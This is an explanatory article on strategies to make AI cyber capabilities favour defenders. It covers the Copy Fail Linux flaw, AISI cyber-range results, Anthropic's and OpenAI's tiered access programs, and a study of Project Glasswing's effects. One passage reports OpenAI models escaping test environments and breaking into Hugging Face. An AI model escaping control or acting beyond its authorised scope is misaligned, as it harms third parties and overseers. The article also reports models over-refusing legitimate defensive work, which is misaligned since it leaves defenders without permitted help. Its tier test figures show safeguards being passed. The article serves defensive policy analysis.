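# Strategies to Tilt AI Cyber Capabilities Toward Defenders

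## How software flaws become attacks, and what it means to favor defenders

Strategies to tilt AI cyber capabilities toward defenders are steps that governments, companies and foundations take so that artificial intelligence helps the people who protect computer systems more than the people who break into them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. By 2026 several could read the source code of widely used software, find mistakes that human reviewers had missed for years, and write programs that exploit them. Both a hospital's security staff and a gang that wants to extort the hospital can use that ability.

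A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a flaw. Most large programs contain flaws that nobody has noticed. Whether one of them leads to an attack depends largely on who finds it first, how soon a fix exists, and how long people keep running the old version.

### The life of one flaw

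The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, runs most of the world's servers. In 2026 researchers published a flaw in it that they named Copy Fail, and the flaw's timeline shows each stage.

In January 2017, kernel developers sped up the code that handles encrypted data by having it decrypt the data in place, according to *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy. The change also helped make it possible for any ordinary user of a machine to become its administrator, with control over everything on it. An attacker still had to get onto the machine first, for example with a stolen password or as a paying customer on a shared server.

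Nobody reported Copy Fail for nine years. An attacker who finds a flaw before it is reported has a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. Attackers have good reason to keep zero-days secret, so it is hard to say whether anyone found Copy Fail earlier.

On March 23, 2026, Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, reported a nine-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel to the kernel's security team. He had found it with Xint Code, Theori's AI tool for analyzing source code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*. Lee followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes after an agreed delay, usually 90 days. The delay gives the maker time to write a fix, but it protects users only while nobody else finds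 the same flaw. Someone else is more likely to find it once many people can run similar tools on the same code.

The fix took nine days. Developers added it to the kernel's source code on April 1, according to a security notice from UCLA (2026). Strictly, Copy Fail stopped being a zero-day then, though headlines kept using the term. Because Linux is open source, anyone can compare the code before and after a repair and try to work out what was wrong with the old version. The repair was public for four weeks while most administrators had no notice that anything needed fixing. On April 22 the kernel team assigned the flaw a CVE, CVE-2026-31431, which is a number in a public catalog that lets software vendors, scanning tools and administrators refer to the same flaw.

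Theori published the details on April 29, 37 days after Lee's report. That made Copy Fail a known flaw, one that is already public and usually has a fix that some users have not installed. According to UCLA, a working exploit appeared within 24 hours. SecPod's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), a security vendor's analysis, reports that it was released with the announcement. The exploit was a 732-byte script that ran unchanged on every mainstream version of Linux. By April 30, UCLA was passing on reports of real attacks.

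At this stage, attackers need only the public exploit and an unpatched machine, not the skill to find flaws. For Copy Fail, the time between disclosure and exploitation was about one day. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that this interval had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

Administrators who cannot install every update at once often start from an exploited-flaw list, a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the best-known one, called KEV, and the firm VulnCheck keeps another. Copy Fail was not yet on CISA's list on April 30, as Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* noted. CISA added it in May. Administrators who waited for the listing started at least slightly after the attackers did.

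The last stage has no fixed end. A kernel fix reaches a machine only after the company or project that packages Linux for that machine has included it in an update and the owner has installed the update and, usually, restarted. Some owners do this the same night, but some devices never get the fix because their makers no longer issue updates. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organizations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI finds old flaws faster. By December 2026 the agency was advising organizations to install fixes within hours, not days, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

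### Three kinds of flaw

What went wrong in the first place decides which remedies can help.

A memory-safety error is a bug that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Suppose a program sets aside room for 20 characters of a customer's name and copies in whatever it receives. A 200-character entry would overwrite the memory next to that space, and an attacker who chooses the characters carefully may get the computer to run them as instructions. Irregular, a company that tests the attack skills of AI models, describes a real case in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a memory error in a widely used open-source database and built an exploit that let an attacker on the same network run commands on the server.

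A logic flaw is a mistake in the rules a program's code sets, and it doesn't involve a memory error. Astra also found a logic flaw on an up-to-date phone that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Antiy classes Copy Fail as a logic flaw rather than traditional memory corruption. Writing the kernel in a memory-safe language (one such as Rust, Go or Java, which prevents most memory-safety errors) would therefore not by itself have ruled out Copy Fail.

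A configuration flaw is a mistake in how the owner set up the software, which may itself be sound. AISI, for example, accidentally misconfigured the router in a simulated company network it had built to test models. A machine outside the network could then forge connections that seemed to come from inside and reach protected services. An update from the router's maker would not fix this, so the owner has to find the wrong setting. AI models can help with the search, and AISI used them in July 2026 to look for such errors on its own research platform.

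### Why one skill serves both sides

To find a flaw, a person or a model reads the code, guesses an input the programmer did not foresee, tries it and watches what happens. The result is a description of the weakness, often with an input that triggers it. A maintainer (the person, often unpaid, who looks after an open-source project) can use this description as a bug report, and an attacker can use it to start building an exploit. Defenders also have reasons to write exploits, because a working one proves that the flaw is real and shows how urgently it needs fixing.

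In testimony to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole described AI models as "friendly attackers" that can find weaknesses before malicious attackers do. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell such models, but governments describe the problem in much the same way. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* explains that the same discoveries can help software developers and, at greater speed and scale, the people who exploit them.

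The best-known examples come from an AI vendor, Anthropic. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a program giving selected defenders early use of the company's strongest model, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic says that the model needed almost no human guidance and that the maintainers have since patched both flaws. An attacker could have used the same method to find them.

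Once a flaw is found, an attacker needs only one machine that still has it, while defenders have to write a repair, test it, distribute it and get it installed everywhere. But defenders can also search their own code before they release it, and one repair to shared code protects everyone who installs it. Opinions differ on which side gains overall. The Record reported that the NCSC fears attackers who can compress weeks of scouting and flaw-finding into minutes may gain the advantage. A commentary for the defense think tank RUSI argues that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will come from whatever AI does not yet do well, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment, or recruiting insiders.

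### What models could do at the end of 2026

AISI measures attack skill on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must take full control of. Its range The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models had solved a range with much stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. The range took five months to build and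 was solved the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The December result is good evidence of what a model can do once it is inside a network, but much weaker evidence about break-ins from outside, because a router mistake let the models start further in than AISI had intended, though without login credentials. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. However, AISI calls its findings a floor, since a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve them. Peter Haigh,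 the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, did not consider the test proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. He did think it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI and tested real products, found a similar limit. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest class.

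Price may matter as much as skill. Help Net Security reported that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Meserole told the subcommittee that small water utilities, clinics and local governments may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past, and that automation is likely to change this. That is easy to believe when a run costs a few hundred dollars per network, even allowing for what an attacker would spend on getting in and getting around safeguards.

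### Favoring defenders, in four quantities

A measure favors defenders when it leaves attackers with fewer usable openings than they would otherwise have had. Neither giving defenders a strong model nor finding many flaws is enough by itself. Four quantities help to judge whether a measure favors defenders.

- Reach is how much of the important software or equipment a measure touches. A search of the Linux kernel touches most of the world's servers, and a search of one hospital's booking system touches one hospital.
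- Lead time is how long defenders have a capability before attackers have its equal. AISI found that recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, so a head start with a closed model may last about that long.
- Conversion is the share of flaws found that end as fixes installed on the machines at risk. If a model finds 100 flaws, maintainers repair 40 of them and half the affected machines get the updates, conversion is 20 percent.
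- Leakage is the help a defensive measure gives to attackers. The Copy Fail script let administrators test their own machines and handed everyone else a working attack.

The lead-time figure is the least certain of the four examples. AISI measured the gap on models that predate Mythos Preview's jump, and warned that the measurement does not predict whether open models will match that jump. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

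Improving one of these quantities can also worsen another. Giving more organizations a strong model widens reach but adds places from which the model can leak. Publishing a flaw early may hurry owners into updating, which raises conversion, but it also tells attackers where to look. A later comparison of costs combines all four quantities in one formula, but even without it, zero conversion clearly means no benefit, since finding a flaw makes users no safer if nobody repairs it.

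### Who has to choose

Anthropic names AI developers, software companies, security researchers, open-source maintainers and governments as having essential roles. The list omits the people who run the machines, who were responsible for the last step in the Copy Fail case. It should also include foundations, because much of the code that everyone depends on has no owner with a budget. The table lists the measures in sequence and shows who decides on each.

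| Measure | Who decides | What it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to the strongest models | AI companies, sometimes with governments | Lead time |
| AI agents and subsidies for developers | Foundations, governments, AI companies | Reach, and the cost of finding and repairing flaws |
| Repair of open-source code | Maintainers and those who fund them | Conversion |
| Memory-safe languages | Software makers and maintainers | The number of memory-safety errors in critical code |
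| Memory-safe hardware | Chip and device makers, large buyers | How easily attackers can exploit such errors in old code |
| Duties on software makers | Legislators and regulators | The flaws that makers ship, and how fast they fix them |
| Removal of exposed systems and unsupported devices | Network owners, and governments for their own agencies | The number of machines an attacker can get at |
| Limits on open-weight models | Model developers and governments | Lead time |
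| National strategies | Governments | Which of the other measures get money, staff and legal force |

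## Choosing who gets early access to the strongest models

The first measure in that table is early access, which AI companies mostly control. A company that has trained a model able to find and exploit flaws has to decide who may use it first and on what terms. Differential access means making that decision so that defenders gain more than attackers. It mainly gives defenders lead time. If the makers of browsers and operating systems can search their own code with a strong model for six months before criminals have one as capable, they can fix some of the flaws the criminals would have found.

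Anthropic and OpenAI both ran early-access programs in 2026. Anthropic started with about 50 organizations and added more in stages. OpenAI invited a much larger group to prove who they were and what they worked on, and reserved its most permissive models for a smaller subset.

### A procedure for deciding

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) trace the term "differential access" to their own May 2025 report, which also proposed a procedure for AI developers.

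The developer first assesses the model's skill as a stand-in for the danger it poses in practice, which depends on things that are hard to measure, such as how quickly criminals would adopt it. The suggested scale, which follows one from AISI, runs from no skill, through that of a practitioner with 3 to 10 years of experience, to that of a well-resourced state. A model's overall rating is its highest score on any kind of task, so a model that rates 2 on one kind and 5 on another is a 5. The developer also has to account for improvements by outsiders, who can cheaply raise a model's skill with extra tools and further training.

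Next comes a choice among three approaches.

- Promote Access means spreading the model widely and helping defenders take it up, sometimes by publishing it outright. It suits models that are no better at attack than those anyone can already download.
- Manage Access means tiers. Trusted defenders get a version with fewer restrictions, and everyone else gets one that blocks risky work.
- Deny by Default means that only a few selected defenders get the model. It suits a model that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. At the extreme, a government could keep the model to itself and run it against other organizations' networks as a testing service, so that they would receive the findings without ever touching the model.

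Early access depends on the defender as well as the model. A developer might give a cloud provider a model with almost no restrictions but withhold it from a small business that cannot keep its accounts secure.

The developer selects defenders by asking how much harm would follow if attackers got into an organization, and whether its staff could use the model safely and well. Keystone defenders, such as Apple, Microsoft or a large cloud provider, rate high on both. Low-maturity critical actors, such as many water utilities, matter a great deal to the public but lack the staff to run such a tool. Force multipliers, such as independent security researchers, are not critical themselves, but their work protects others. The 2025 procedure ranks keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors ahead of force multipliers.

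The developer then checks each candidate's record and security practices, ties access to verified identities, and monitors use. As defenders fix the worst flaws and the surrounding safeguards improve, the developer admits more of them.

Low-maturity critical actors are probably the hardest group to serve. Keystone defenders have money and strong reasons to get the newest tools on their own, but a water utility may have neither the staff nor a supplier that will build something for it. Restricting access too much also risks what the procedure's designers call an offensive overhang, in which defenders lack a capability that a hostile state has built or stolen.

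### Anthropic's closed circle

Anthropic's program began close to Deny by Default. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing with eleven other founding organizations: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use on their own code and on open-source code. Google develops competing models but joined as a partner with software to protect, and its cloud was one of the platforms through which participants could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public because it had not yet built safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

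Almost everyone on that list is a keystone defender. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, announced a second, broader group of about 150 new organizations based in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

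In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organizations had Mythos Preview at that point, well under 1 percent of that number. The program's reach was wider than this percentage suggests, because many members maintain software that others depend on.

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on the company's less capable Opus and Sonnet models (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). The merged program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a new review for the models they already used.

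Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports Anthropic's test of how much the tiers differ. The company gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges that required a multistage attack. Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the lowest tier, Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and 4 succeeded. In the middle tier, Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34. The step from Defense Access to Red Team Access therefore gives users substantial attack ability and deserves the strictest vetting. The test covered only open requests for attack work, so it doesn't show how well the blocks work against a user who disguises a request, or how often they stop ordinary defensive work.

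### OpenAI's verified access

In December 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to give security professionals tiered access to its models' hacking capabilities for defense. The models' success rate in hacking contests had risen from 27 percent with GPT-5 to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle*. OpenAI called the resulting program Trusted Access for Cyber.

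OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from April, sets out tiers of access, with stricter vetting, monitoring and security commitments for more powerful or permissive models. The lowest tier is for ordinary users who want to secure their own code, and the highest is for organizations that can protect others at scale. OpenAI intended to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through intermediaries, such as firms that run security for other organizations.

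On May 7, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). On August 10, it added two tiers to Daybreak, its wider program for defenders. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models with fewer blocks. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Filters outside the model can block a user's request, and the model itself may decline it because of how OpenAI trained it. Blue access removes the filters but not the trained refusals. Removing the filters made almost no difference for requests such as building chains of exploits or getting around a login. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of these requests, and the same model with Blue access completed 2.0 percent.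 GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 percent.

Not every defender needs Red, though. On OpenAI's test of finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model. OpenAI attributes this partly to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

OpenAI launched its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Selected organizations in the Daybreak program got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company reserved the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5 for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). OpenAI counts "thousands" of security professionals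 in Daybreak, while Anthropic counts organizations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the detailed terms of its three tiers, which the table sets beside OpenAI's two.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens up | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Identity check; target decision time of two days |
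| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations only | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Up to 75 users; background checks; target of two weeks, with delays |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations only | Authorized attack tests on systems such as power grids and flight systems | Up to 25 users; joint review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Finding flaws, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes | Identity check and monitoring; hardware security keys for individuals |
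| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations and individuals | Advanced flaw research, exploit validation, security testing | As for Blue, with a separate request for the specialized models |

The two designs have become more alike. In April Anthropic protected its lead by not releasing the model. By August it was selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with blocks on any cyber work that could help attackers, much as OpenAI does with Astra. Once a company does this, defenders keep their head start only as long as the blocks on the public version hold.

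### A few defenders or many

The case for limiting early access to a small group is that wider access makes it more likely attackers will get the model too. Each approved account adds people, laptops and passwords through which they can gain access. A company can get to know 50 organizations and look closely at how each uses the model, which is much harder with thousands of individuals. Approved defenders also become targets, since breaking into one of them may be the easiest way to reach the model.

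OpenAI argues for wide access because "attackers will not wait." In its April plan, the company argues that advanced cyber skills will not stay with a few American companies for long and that criminals already benefit from mid-tier models, so limiting access to a short list of approved partners mainly holds back the defenders who are not on it. OpenAI instead proposes "controlled acceleration," which means quickly giving strong models to trusted defenders across government and industry while monitoring their use and keeping the ability to cut off anyone who misuses them.

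How much early access helps defenders depends on how long the lead lasts. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that open-weight models were about eight months behind the best closed ones, and AISI estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks. By any of these estimates, a company that spends months reviewing applicants uses up much of the head start.

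Who needs early access also depends on the kind of flaw. Limiting access to a small group works well for flaws in shared software, because one maker can find and fix a browser bug for everyone. It does little about configuration flaws. Nobody at Microsoft will check a hospital's router settings, so the hospital, or someone working for it, needs access too.

Defenders' capacity to turn discovered flaws into fixes also limits what wider access can achieve. By June, Anthropic had concluded that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. The argument for wide access is therefore strongest for organizations that can fix their own systems, and weaker for people who would mostly send reports to maintainers who already have too many.

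In June, Ee and Kraprayoon wrote that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access to a model into defensive capacity where it was most needed. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities have old equipment, few security staff and systems that they cannot easily shut down, and access to a strong model changes none of that. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricting access with imposing a lockdown in a pandemic, where the delay is useful only if someone uses it to make and distribute a vaccine.

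They propose three steps. Triage means deciding whom to help first, based on how many others they protect (a security provider with hundreds of customers) or how serious an attack on them would be (a power or water system). Translation means turning the model into tools that fit a particular workplace, for example by testing them on a digital replica of a plant's control system. Distribution means sending engineers to install the tools and teach people to use them. They cite as a precedent a US health research agency's program that is putting more than $40 million into automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospitals. The program shows that a government can pay for this kind of work, but it has not yet shown that hospitals end up safer.

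Since then both companies have taken up part of the idea by selling results instead of access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background. A customer might receive suggested patches but cannot ask for an exploit. OpenAI's partners, which include CrowdStrike, Cisco, IBM and Accenture, work on similar terms. Selling results reaches more defenders with less leakage than handing out accounts, but two gaps remain. A utility that buys from none of these vendors gets nothing. And Anthropic's own scanning product, Claude Security, gives detailed findings on the condition that the customer owns the code, which is difficult to enforce for open-source code because anyone can copy it into their own project.

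### How access programs go wrong

The most obvious failure is that the wrong person gets access. An approved company may bring in a contractor whom the AI company has never checked, or a criminal may steal an employee's credentials. Several of Anthropic's rules seem designed for such cases. An organization cannot extend its access to outside testers, so the testing firm must submit its own application. At least every seven days, members must replace the keys that let their software use the model. In the higher tiers, if a company exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

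The checks on members are weaker than the rules. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, which establishes who they are but not what they intend. Organizations attest that they have the required security controls, so the company is relying on their word. That leaves a lot for monitoring to catch, and monitoring depends on access to members' data. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data for monitoring, but organizations that already have an exemption from retention can keep it for internal work. A leak at one of those organizations would be harder to notice. Useful measures of such a program include how many accounts the company has suspended, how it found them and how long they had been active.

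A careful, honest user can still run an agent that does something nobody authorized. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from internal test environments and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and code. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. The Vanguard USA reports that the company trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of that incident, and that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behavior. OpenAI also advises customers to run such agents in closed environments and to state exactly which systems the agents may access. Identity checks don't help with this problem, so the relevant evidence is a record of agents acting outside their assigned scope, including attempts a control stopped.

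Programs can also fail by blocking the people they exist to help. Many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In the clearest case, Hugging Face's own responders could not use frontier models during the same break-in, Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. He thought Daybreak Blue fixed that gap. Some researchers disagree, complaining that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, reports The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. Anthropic warns approved members that its safeguards may still block permitted work.

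Neither company's test results settle this, because both companies tested only requests for attack techniques. It would be more useful to measure the share of ordinary defensive requests that each tier wrongly refuses, broken down by task. If defenders start moving routine work to open-weight models, that is a sign the share is too high.

Access also gives AI companies power over the security industry. A testing firm with Red Team Access can offer customers a service that other firms cannot. Anthropic publishes its criteria, and a small firm can qualify with two certified testers, a redacted report or client reference, and a business registration at least a year old, so new firms have to wait. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model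 themselves. OpenAI chooses which firms can build its cyber models into their services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 of them, nearly all large and well known. Both companies also sell their own security tools, so they are deciding on access for firms that may compete with them. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to this kind of work. Until one exists, a regulator could at least ask each company how many applicants it has rejected, by size and type.

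Access also depends on country. The first Glasswing group consisted mostly of large US firms, as Ee and Kraprayoon pointed out, although much of the world's critical software and equipment comes from elsewhere. The June expansion helped, and OpenAI has promised to extend access to democratic allies over time. But the US government takes part in reviewing applicants for Anthropic's top tier. According to Anthropic, the government has also issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though the company was offering scans with Mythos 5 by late August. A foreign grid operator that relies on these models therefore depends on decisions its own government may have no say in, which is one reason some governments want their own access arrangements.

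## What early access has done for the companies that got it

Early access is worthwhile only if it makes the software of the companies that get it harder to attack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure this. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, counted the flaws that members of Project Glasswing disclosed before and after they received Claude Mythos Preview, and compared the counts with those of companies that could not get the model. Members disclosed far more flaws and fixed reported ones about as fast as before. It is much harder to tell whether this prevented any attacks.

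### How the comparison works

Thirteen firms in Mosk's data had access: the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms bar companies under Chinese or Russian control from using its models, so none of these firms could have joined. A European or American company might have gained access in the June expansion without being identified, because Anthropic did not publish a full list of new members. The nine Russian firms in the sample add almost nothing to the comparison, because they disclosed only 10 flaws in total in a year.

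The main sample runs from October 2025 to September 2026. The regression, a method called difference-in-differences, has the form

log(1 + N) = the firm's usual level + the month's general level + β × access

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public that month. In effect, Mosk measured how much each firm's count rose after April, in proportional terms, and subtracted the rise at the Chinese firms. The firm's usual level takes out permanent differences, such as Microsoft having more software than a router maker. The month's level takes out anything that affected all firms alike. The remainder, β, is the effect of access, provided that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

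Nobody can observe what would have happened without early access, but Mosk ran two checks. The gap between the groups showed no significant trend in the months before access, and Mosk found no effect when using a pretend launch date one year earlier.

### More flaws, fixed about as fast

Mosk estimated that access multiplied a firm's disclosures by about 2.2 (β = 0.784). A Glasswing firm had been disclosing 29 flaws a month, so that is about 36 more a month. The multiple stays between 2.0 and 2.4 when any single firm is left out.

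High-impact flaws, those that could do more than the median amount of damage, rose about two and a half times. Flaws that attackers can use over a network without a password or the victim's help roughly doubled. Models find memory-safety errors most easily, because a crash confirms them, but flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much.

Credited finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm a month. This increase is the most direct sign that access produced new discoveries, but it accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Individual researchers with no stated employer, who could use only public models, tripled their reports to these firms, from about 11 to 33 per firm a month. Some of the measured effect probably reflects more people searching well-known products with the tools available to them.

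Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Their overall activity did not fall. If they moved because the firms were now finding the same flaws first, some of the program's benefit reached software outside it. The shift per person is small, though, at about one fewer flaw in Glasswing code every two years for researchers who had done most of their work there. Their flaw counts were also drifting down during 2025, so the launch may explain only part of the fall.

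Mosk measured repair speed using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers. Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still shipped a typical fix within a day. But both measures cover only flaws that makers had fixed or disclosed, so they would miss a growing backlog of unfixed flaws inside a company.

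### Fewer exploited in proportion, the same in number

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The exploitation dates come from the exploited-flaw lists kept by CISA and VulnCheck.

The table shows this result beside the same test against 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not launch partners, including security vendors, chip makers and banks. For that group, Mosk used only flaws published by May 2026, before the June expansion.

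| Effect of access on Glasswing firms | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per month | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, not significant |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, not significant | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
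| Number exploited within three months | Not estimated (too few cases) | No significant change |

The last row changes how to read the three above it. Across all 13 firms, about 6.5 of the flaws disclosed each month were used in attacks within three months, both before and after the launch. If the firms disclose 380 flaws in a month and attackers use 6.5 of them, the share is 1.7 percent. If the firms then disclose 760 and attackers still use 6.5, the share halves without any drop in attacks, which Mosk calls dilution.

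The constant count is useful evidence about leakage. Each disclosure shows attackers where a flaw was, and many users are slow to install the fix, so doubling disclosures could have doubled attacks. Mosk found that attackers did not exploit noticeably more flaws within three months, even though researchers published working exploits for the new flaws at about the usual rate, which gave attackers more material to work with.

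The falling share of exploited flaws is much weaker evidence of attacks prevented. A company prevents an attack when it removes a flaw that somebody would otherwise have found and used. Criminal groups may have been close to finding some of the extra flaws, while others might have sat unnoticed for another twenty years. The share falls in both cases. It also falls partly because of how the flaws are found, since a company that scans its own code finds flaws without an attack, whereas many zero-days come to light because somebody caught an attacker using them.

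Prevention should eventually reduce the number of zero-days in Glasswing firms' products. That number had not changed significantly after six months, but this is a short time to look. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch, and these firms have only about four a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect. Mosk's estimate for all flaws exploited within three months is a fall of about a third relative to the 26 firms, but the standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of two thirds to a rise of nearly 40 percent. Mosk treats the lower probability of exploitation as suggestive rather than established.

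Averages can hide individual failures, such as one from November. Broadcom, a launch partner, owns VMware, whose vCenter software manages companies' virtual servers. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) relays a finding by Google's threat researchers that a suspected Chinese espionage group was already using a vCenter zero-day in attacks by early September. Broadcom took over two more months to issue a fix. It had been disclosing about six times as many flaws a month as before the launch. This case does not show that the program failed, but anyone claiming that the program prevented attacks would need to know whether Broadcom had scanned the affected code with Mythos, and what the model reported.

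### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers, which have big security teams and strong reasons to try every new tool, so they would probably have searched harder in 2026 anyway. Mosk tested part of this by allowing for a separate jump in February, when Anthropic publicly released Claude Opus 4.6. With that change, the increase dated to Mythos Preview falls from about 120 percent to about 63 percent, and an increase of about 57 percent dates from February. The split is rough because launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, and those weeks count toward the February increase.

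The Chinese firms are also an unusual comparison group. They averaged 0.6 disclosed flaws a month before the launch, and even the 27 best-known ones averaged about five. Numbers this small can distort the regression, where going from no flaws to one counts as a doubling. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for over two fifths of the group's flaws. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. Mosk found no sign that disclosure practice changed around April, but could not rule out that the authorities withheld flaws from every public database.

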